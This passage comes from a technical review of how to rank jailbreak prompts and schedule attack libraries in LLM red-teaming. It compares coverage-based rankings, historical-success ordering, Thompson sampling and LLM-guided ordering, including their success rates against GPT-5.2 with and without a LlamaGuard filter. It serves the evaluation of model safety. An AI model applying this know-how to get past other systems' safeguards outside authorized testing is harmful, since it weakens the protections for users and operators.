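The revised paper's other experiment is more relevant to an evaluator looking for model failures. Failed attacks make up 70% of the pool, and a good ranking should put the successful 30% first. After half of the batches, RACC had found 110 to 115 successful attacks, depending on the score, while EN had found 88.7 on average. RACC had also covered 38.1 of the 44 harm categories, and EN had covered 33.1.

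RACC found 24% to 30% more successes than EN. In the first version, the success rate with RACC's scores on SORRY-Bench was 57% to 62% higher than with EN. The two results aren't directly comparable, because taking half the pool includes many prompts that a strict threshold would reject.

A random order would find half of the pool's successes by the midpoint. RACC's lowest count, 110, is therefore better than chance only if the pool contains fewer than 220 successes, and EN's 88.7 only if it contains fewer than about 177. If the pool contained 200, for example, a random order would find 100, so RACC would do better than chance and EN would not.

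The chance level for categories depends on how many batches each category has. Suppose every category has the same number, and one batch is enough to count the category as reached. The formula for a random sample then gives these averages after half of the batches:

| Batches per category | Categories reached by a random order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 33.1 |
| 3 | 38.6 |
| 4 | 41.3 |

With two batches per category, EN's result equals the average for a random order, and RACC reaches five more categories. With three batches per category, RACC's 38.1 is no better than random. If a category counts only when the ranking reaches a successful attack in it, the evaluator should count only the batches that contain a successful attack, which lowers the average expected from a random order.

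So we can't credit the extra categories to RACC without knowing how the batches are distributed. Shuffling the same batches 1,000 times and counting the categories reached would easily settle this.

### What the batches change

The revised experiments use category-consistent batches, which keep prompts of the same category together. An evaluator with a large unlabeled corpus would have to classify the prompts before forming such batches. If category labels are available, the evaluator could also just take one batch from each category in turn. With at least 44 batches in the first half, that method would reach all 44 categories.

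Batches can also make a weak score look stronger. Suppose a score ranks a valid prompt above an invalid one 60% of the time, the scores are normally distributed, and each batch contains ten prompts that are either all valid or all invalid. Averaging the scores in each batch would rank a valid batch above an invalid one 79% of the time, because random errors partly cancel out. RACC measures the gain of a whole batch, not an average, so the exact effect would differ. Still, its accuracy on batches may not hold for single prompts.

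If some batches mix valid and invalid prompts, however, no order of the batches could reach an AUC of 0.75, so EI would have achieved more than two thirds of the possible improvement.

### Recomputing the gains

The results also depend on whether the ranking recomputes coverage gains after each batch. Either one-shot ranking or greedy ordering could have produced the published scores.

The difference is small if the rewordings repeat prompts in the base set, because they add little coverage from the start. It is larger if they repeat other candidates in the pool, because only greedy ordering would move them down the list.

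Recomputing the gains should also help a ranking reach more categories. But it could hurt in the attack pool, where the many failed attempts may make successful attacks on the same requests look redundant. Evaluators can't assume that greedy ordering would improve on the published results if those came from one-shot ranking. A replication should report results for both methods.

### Information from earlier successes

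RACC has another advantage over EN because its calibration set favors prompts from the same benchmark that have already jailbroken the target model. Other successful prompts may activate RACC's concepts more strongly than failed ones only because they resemble the calibration prompts. This advantage has little to do with how RACC measures coverage.

EN has no access to these earlier results. A fairer baseline would use the same successful prompts but not the target model's hidden states. For example, it could rank candidates by how similar their text embeddings are to those of the successful prompts. If this baseline found as many failures as RACC, the earlier results would explain RACC's lead over EN, and the hidden states would add little.

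This method would probably favor repeats of known failures, so the comparison should count distinct failures as well as successful attacks. Repeating the RACC experiment with a calibration set of failed jailbreak attempts would show how much its result depends on knowing which attacks worked before.

### An experiment to fill the gap

The missing comparison would not be expensive on a small open model. An evaluator could run it in five steps:

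1. Collect about 5,000 jailbreak prompts from at least two corpora, with labels for harm category and attack family. Add 500 harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as the safe prompts in OR-Bench.
2. Set aside the calibration prompts and the base set, and make sure that the requests in them do not appear in the pool.
3. Run every prompt in the pool on the target model, judge all the responses, and have people check a sample of the judgments.
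4. Order single prompts with each method, without showing it the test results. Only the stratified baseline may use the harm labels.
5. Count the distinct failures among the first 50, 100 and 200 prompts, treating each pair of harm category and attack family as one kind.

Once the evaluator has the results from step 3, they can score any number of prompt orders by looking up which prompts succeeded. The small fine-tuned judge from SORRY-Bench would take a little over two minutes to judge each model's 5,500 responses. Generating the responses would take longer, but the evaluator only has to do it once.

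The choice of baselines matters most, because each one tests a different explanation for RACC's results.

| Ranking method | What it would test |
|---|---|
| 1,000 random orders | Does RACC beat chance? |
| Random order, balanced across harm categories | Is a balance of topics enough? |
| Farthest-first with a text encoder | Is the text of the prompts enough? |
| Similarity to successful calibration prompts | Does the gain come from earlier results? |
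| Greedy TKNC, and EN in reverse | Do safety concepts improve on neurons? |
| RACC with 64 random directions | Does it matter which directions RACC uses? |
| RACC, one-shot and greedy | Does recomputing the gains help? |

The random directions are a particularly useful control because they keep RACC's layers, formulas and number of concepts but remove the link to harmful prompts. The evaluator should rescale their activations so that the thresholds select a similar share of prompts as RACC's concepts do. If ranking by random directions then finds as many distinct failures, RACC may still be useful for spreading out tests, but extracting safety concepts adds nothing.

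A single pool could give a misleading answer. In the earlier example pool, random samples of 50 averaged 3.8 kinds of failure, so a ranking that found five could easily have been lucky, though luck would be hard to accept as the explanation for seven. The evaluator could draw 100 smaller pools from the 5,500 prompts and compare the methods on each. These pools would overlap, so the evaluator should also repeat the experiment on several target models, including recent ones.

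The comparison also has to account for compute, so methods that use less of it should get extra tests to offset RACC's reading passes and calibration. If RACC beats random sampling but not farthest-first, an evaluator would do better to use farthest-first with the text encoder.

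## Ranking by past success and live feedback

A coverage ranking ignores how likely each prompt is to succeed. The main alternative is to start with the prompts that have worked most often and reorder the rest as new results come in.

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* tests this on a fixed library of 30 attacks, each a procedure that turns a harmful request into a jailbreak prompt. For each of 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, a scheduling policy orders the 30 attacks. The evaluator runs them one at a time, stopping at the first success or after five attempts. The main score is Success@5, the share of requests for which an attack succeeds within five attempts.

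The historical success rates come from 50 other requests. Running 30 attacks on 50 requests takes 1,500 runs, while the test on GPT-5.2 with historical ranking needed only about 260 attempts. The history is therefore well worth using if it already exists, but collecting it for a single test takes many extra runs.

### Four policies

- **Historical ranking** sorts the attacks by their ASR on the 50 earlier requests. Every new request gets the same order.
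- **Language-model ranking** gives GPT-4o the request, descriptions of the target model and the attacks, and the historical ASRs. Its instructions put the most weight on how well an attack suits the request, and discourage near-identical attacks at the top.
- **Thompson sampling** starts from the historical ASRs and updates them after each request.
- **The combined policy** starts from the language model's order and adjusts it using results from earlier requests.

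Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible success rates for each attack, in the form of a Beta distribution. Two numbers, α and β, define the distribution, and its average is α/(α + β). For an attack with historical ASR p, the study sets:

α = 5p + 1

β = 5(1 − p) + 1

The 5 means that the whole history counts as only five tests, so new results soon outweigh it.

Suppose attack X has a historical ASR of 60% and attack Y has one of 40%. X starts with α = 4 and β = 3, for an average of 57%, and Y with α = 3 and β = 4, for an average of 43%. Before each request, the policy draws a random value from each distribution and sorts the attacks by these values. Y ranks above X about 28% of the time, which creates chances to test whether Y works better than its historical ASR suggests.

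If X runs and fails, its β rises to 4 and its average falls to 50%. Y then ranks above X about 38% of the time. If X succeeds instead, its α rises to 5 and its average to 62.5%. Attacks that do not run keep their old values.

The stopping rule biases this feedback. The second attack in the order runs only on requests where the first failed, and these are probably harder than average. Its recorded success rate will therefore tend to be lower than if it had run on every request.

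The combined policy uses a different formula:

score = (31 − position in the language model's order) + log[(1 + successes)/(1 + failures)]

An attack with ten failures and no successes loses 2.4 points, which moves it down only about two places. Feedback can therefore adjust the language model's order slightly but can't quickly correct a bad one.

### Results on GPT-5.2

The table shows Success@5. The last column adds LlamaGuard, a safety filter that checks requests and responses, but the history still comes from tests without it.

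| Policy | With history | Without history | With history, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical ranking | 77% | 19% (random order) | 19% |
| Language-model ranking | 79% | 55% | 28% |
| Thompson sampling | 77.6% | 64% | 25.4% |
| Combined | 79.8% | 61% | 34.6% |

With a relevant history, the choice of policy hardly affects Success@5. The scores differ by at most three percentage points, and each has a standard error of about four points for 100 requests. The policies differ more on the first attempt, where historical ranking succeeded on 36% of requests and the combined policy on 44%.

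Trying weaker attacks also lowers the first-attempt success rate when the history is already good. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, historical ranking succeeded on 92% of requests at the first attempt, compared with 86.2% for Thompson sampling. On Gemma-4-26B, the rates were 59% and 49.8%.

Without history, Thompson sampling did well by learning during the test. Its 64% probably comes from a single run, though, because all the scores without history are whole numbers, while its other scores are averages over five orderings of the requests. Reordering the requests changed its Success@5 by two to eight points in the settings tested with history, so its small lead over the combined policy means little. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Thompson sampling beat uniform random choice on average across 15 open models, and that preferences learned on one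 model partly carried over to others.

Ranking the attacks with the language model used more tokens than it saved. GPT-4o used about 11,900 tokens per request for the ranking, while the combined policy used only about 1,100 fewer attack tokens than historical ranking. A cache supplied about 90% of the ranking input, but the remaining 1,200 or so tokens still exceeded the saving. Thompson sampling used about as few attack tokens as the combined policy and needed no language model.

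### Was the random order an average?

The 19% for random order makes historical ranking look extremely valuable, but it is probably the result of one fixed order.

On DeepSeek, the random order succeeded on 15% of requests at the first attempt (Success@1) and 72% within three (Success@3). Averaged over many random orders, each position has the same chance of success, so Success@3 can be at most three times Success@1, or 45% here. The Gemma scores, 18% and 62%, also exceed the threefold limit.

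It is also unlikely that each request got a new random order. To reach 72% within three attempts on average, at least ten of the 30 attacks would have to work on the average request, so about 33% of first attempts would succeed. The reported 15% is nearly four standard errors lower. Most likely, every request got the same order, and the first attack in it happened to be weak on DeepSeek.

The GPT-5.2 scores (5%, 10% and 19% after one, three and five attempts) probably come from the same procedure, and other evidence suggests an unlucky order, although the scores alone would fit an average. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built the attack library and ran it on ten models. The average ASR on GPT-5.1 was 29.5%, which is the expected success rate of a randomly chosen first attack. GPT-5.2 may be safer and the requests were different, but its 5% after one attempt is much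 lower.

The scheduling study's existing data are enough to calculate the exact chance level. Its difficulty score for each test request is the share of all attacks that fail on that request, which also gives the number that work. Until someone does this calculation, the 58-point gap between historical ranking and random order is not a reliable estimate of how much historical ranking helps.

### When the history is out of date

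Adding the filter cut the Success@5 of historical ranking from 77% to 19%. The filter changed how often attacks worked and which ones worked best. The attack with the best record fell out of the top ten, and another rose from seventh place to first.

The filter blocks many attacks, so part of the drop would have happened under any order. But the combined policy succeeded on 34.6% of the same requests, so a better order could recover at least 15.6 of the 58 points lost.

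Historical ranking had already reached 19% after three attempts, so its fourth and fifth attacks broke no further requests. Sorting by ASR can waste attempts like this even when the history is current. Two attacks that each break 40% of requests will together break only 40% if they break the same ones, but up to 80% if they break different ones. The study did not try a greedy ordering of the historical results, which would account for this overlap by choosing the attack that broke the most requests, then the one that broke the most of those remaining.

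The backtranslation defense, which tries to infer the real request behind a disguised one, cut the first-attempt success of historical ranking from 36% to 12%, but the combined policy still reached 39%. With SmoothLLM, a defense that checks slightly altered copies of each prompt, all four policies had a Success@5 between 51% and 55%.

Past results from another model can also be misleading. In tests by Fang and colleagues, the ASR of individual attacks on GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94%. On GPT-OSS-120B, half of the attacks never worked, but one had an ASR of 82%. Still, half of the attacks had an ASR of at least 50% on seven or more of the ten models, so results from other models are a reasonable starting point if nothing better is available.

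The history also depends on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on three open models. One attack ranked first under keyword matching, with an ASR of 96.0%, and last under a language-model judge, with 2.7%. In a manual review of 50 of its responses on one model, 31 merely restated the request.

The number of attempts can also distort historical ASRs. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 90 attempts will succeed about 60% of the time. An evaluator should therefore use historical ASRs from tests with the same judge and a similar number of attempts.

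The library should also include the plain request, with no attack applied. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with eleven attacks. Three of the larger models gave unsafe responses less often under attack than to the plain requests. The judge may have caused part of this difference, but testing a plain request takes little compute.

### Likely success and novelty

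Success@5 doesn't reward variety. Historical ranking uses the same order every time, so with a budget of five it never runs the other 25 attacks. On DeepSeek, its five attacks succeeded on 99 of the 100 requests, and the first attack alone succeeded on 92. An evaluator would learn that nearly every request can get through, but very little about how many different techniques work.

Stopping at the first success adds to the problem, because the evaluator never finds out whether a second, unrelated attack would also have worked on that request. Coverage gain has the opposite weakness, because it favors prompts that activate new concepts even if the target model is almost certain to refuse them.

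Rewarding success alone can also narrow the range of attacks a model learns to write, as happened in Tava's training runs. In two of the three runs, the variety of attacks first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level, and the loss of variety became clear and lasting only after 20 to 22 of the 24 updates. A ranking can't narrow the pool in this way, but it can keep selecting prompts from the same part of it.

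### Multiplying the two signals

A simple way to combine likely success with novelty is to multiply them:

score = estimated probability of success × coverage gain

A prompt scores close to zero if it is almost certain to fail or adds almost no coverage. Suppose a pool has five prompts, coverage gain is the number of new safety concepts a prompt adds, and the evaluator updates the gain after each choice, as in greedy ordering.

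| Prompt | Concepts | Chance of success | Score at the start | Score after A | Score after A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 80% | 1.6 | chosen | chosen |
| B (rewording of A) | 1, 2 | 75% | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3, 4 | 40% | 0.8 | 0.8 | chosen |
| D | 5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Suppose also that A and B would reveal the same kind of failure, that the others would each reveal a different kind, and that the results are independent. With a budget of three and ties broken alphabetically, the rankings compare as follows:

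| Ranking | First three prompts | Average failures | Average distinct failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | A, B, D | 2.05 | 1.45 |
| Coverage gain | E, D, A | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Product | A, C, D | 1.70 | 1.70 |

Ranking by chance of success finds the most failures, but it uses a test on the rewording. Ranking by coverage starts with a prompt that almost never succeeds. Ranking by the product of the two scores avoids both mistakes, but it puts C ahead of D because C activates two concepts, even though D is more likely to reveal a new kind of failure.

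Live feedback could improve the product further. Greedy coverage treats a prompt as redundant even when the similar prompt before it failed. To help with this, the evaluator could count a concept as covered only after a prompt that activates it has succeeded. If A failed, B would then keep its coverage gain, but its chance of success should fall because it is a rewording of A. If that chance fell below 40%, C would go next.

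The chance of success is hard to estimate because most prompts in a large pool have never run on the target model. The evaluator would have to use the record of their template or attack family instead. The probes that Kirch and colleagues trained on hidden states are another option, but they were much less accurate on unfamiliar attack methods. An estimate of zero would also put a prompt at the bottom of the ranking permanently. Using a Thompson draw as the estimate avoids this, because even an attack with a poor record sometimes gets a high value.

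### Published methods that combine them

Nguyen and Garnett (2022), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, use a product of this kind to search for rare items such as promising drug compounds. For each class of item, they multiply the probability that a candidate belongs to it by the value of finding one more:

score = sum over classes c of p_c × [f(m_c + 1) − f(m_c)]

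Here m_c is the number of items already found in class c, and f is a function that rises more slowly as m_c grows. Their main choice is f(m) = log(m + 1), which makes the first find in a class worth 0.69, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. In a toy example, an existing method that valued every find equally took too many items from the most common and easiest class.

For jailbreak prompts, the classes would be kinds of failure. If only the first failure of each kind has value, the score is the probability that a prompt reveals a new kind. This score matches the aim of maximizing D(B) and needs no hidden states, but it requires a separate probability for each kind.

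If those probabilities are correct and the results are independent, the expected number of distinct failures is monotone and submodular. The 63% guarantee then means that greedy ordering finds, in expectation, at least 63% as many distinct failures as the best order fixed in advance. This guarantee doesn't extend to live feedback in general. Nguyen and Garnett proved that, for a broad family of such scores, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed share of the best expected result when each test can change the estimates for other candidates.

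Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, come closest to a combined ranking of a fixed prompt pool. They subtract instead of multiplying:

score = predicted failure score − λ × similarity to the failures already found

Their method tests a random sample, then fits a statistical model that predicts failures from text embeddings. It uses the predicted scores and their uncertainty to choose the next batch, then refits the model with the new results. It also penalizes similarity, measured by overlap in word sequences, and adjusts the penalty's weight λ during the run to keep the failures varied.

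With a budget of 20,000 tests on BlenderBot-3B, an older chat model, one version found more than three times as many failures as the baselines, and a more varied set. That version edits prompts as well as selecting them, so the result overstates what ranking alone could do. The experiments also looked for offensive output from older models, not jailbreaks of current ones.

Two other systems generate new prompts, but their ways of balancing success and variety could also work for ranking. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses Thompson sampling to choose among 12 risk categories, and a separate rule requires new prompts to vary in features such as role, language and format. Thompson sampling favors categories that have already produced failures, but still picks little-tested ones fairly often because their failure rates are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues caution that the resulting failure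 rates don't estimate how often failures occur in real use.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei et al.) maximizes the total vulnerability score of a set of prompts, but requires the set to meet a minimum level of diversity and reveal weaknesses in a minimum share of threat categories. These requirements prevent a set made up of one successful template. Once the set meets both minimums, however, a repeat of a known failure can count as much as a new one.
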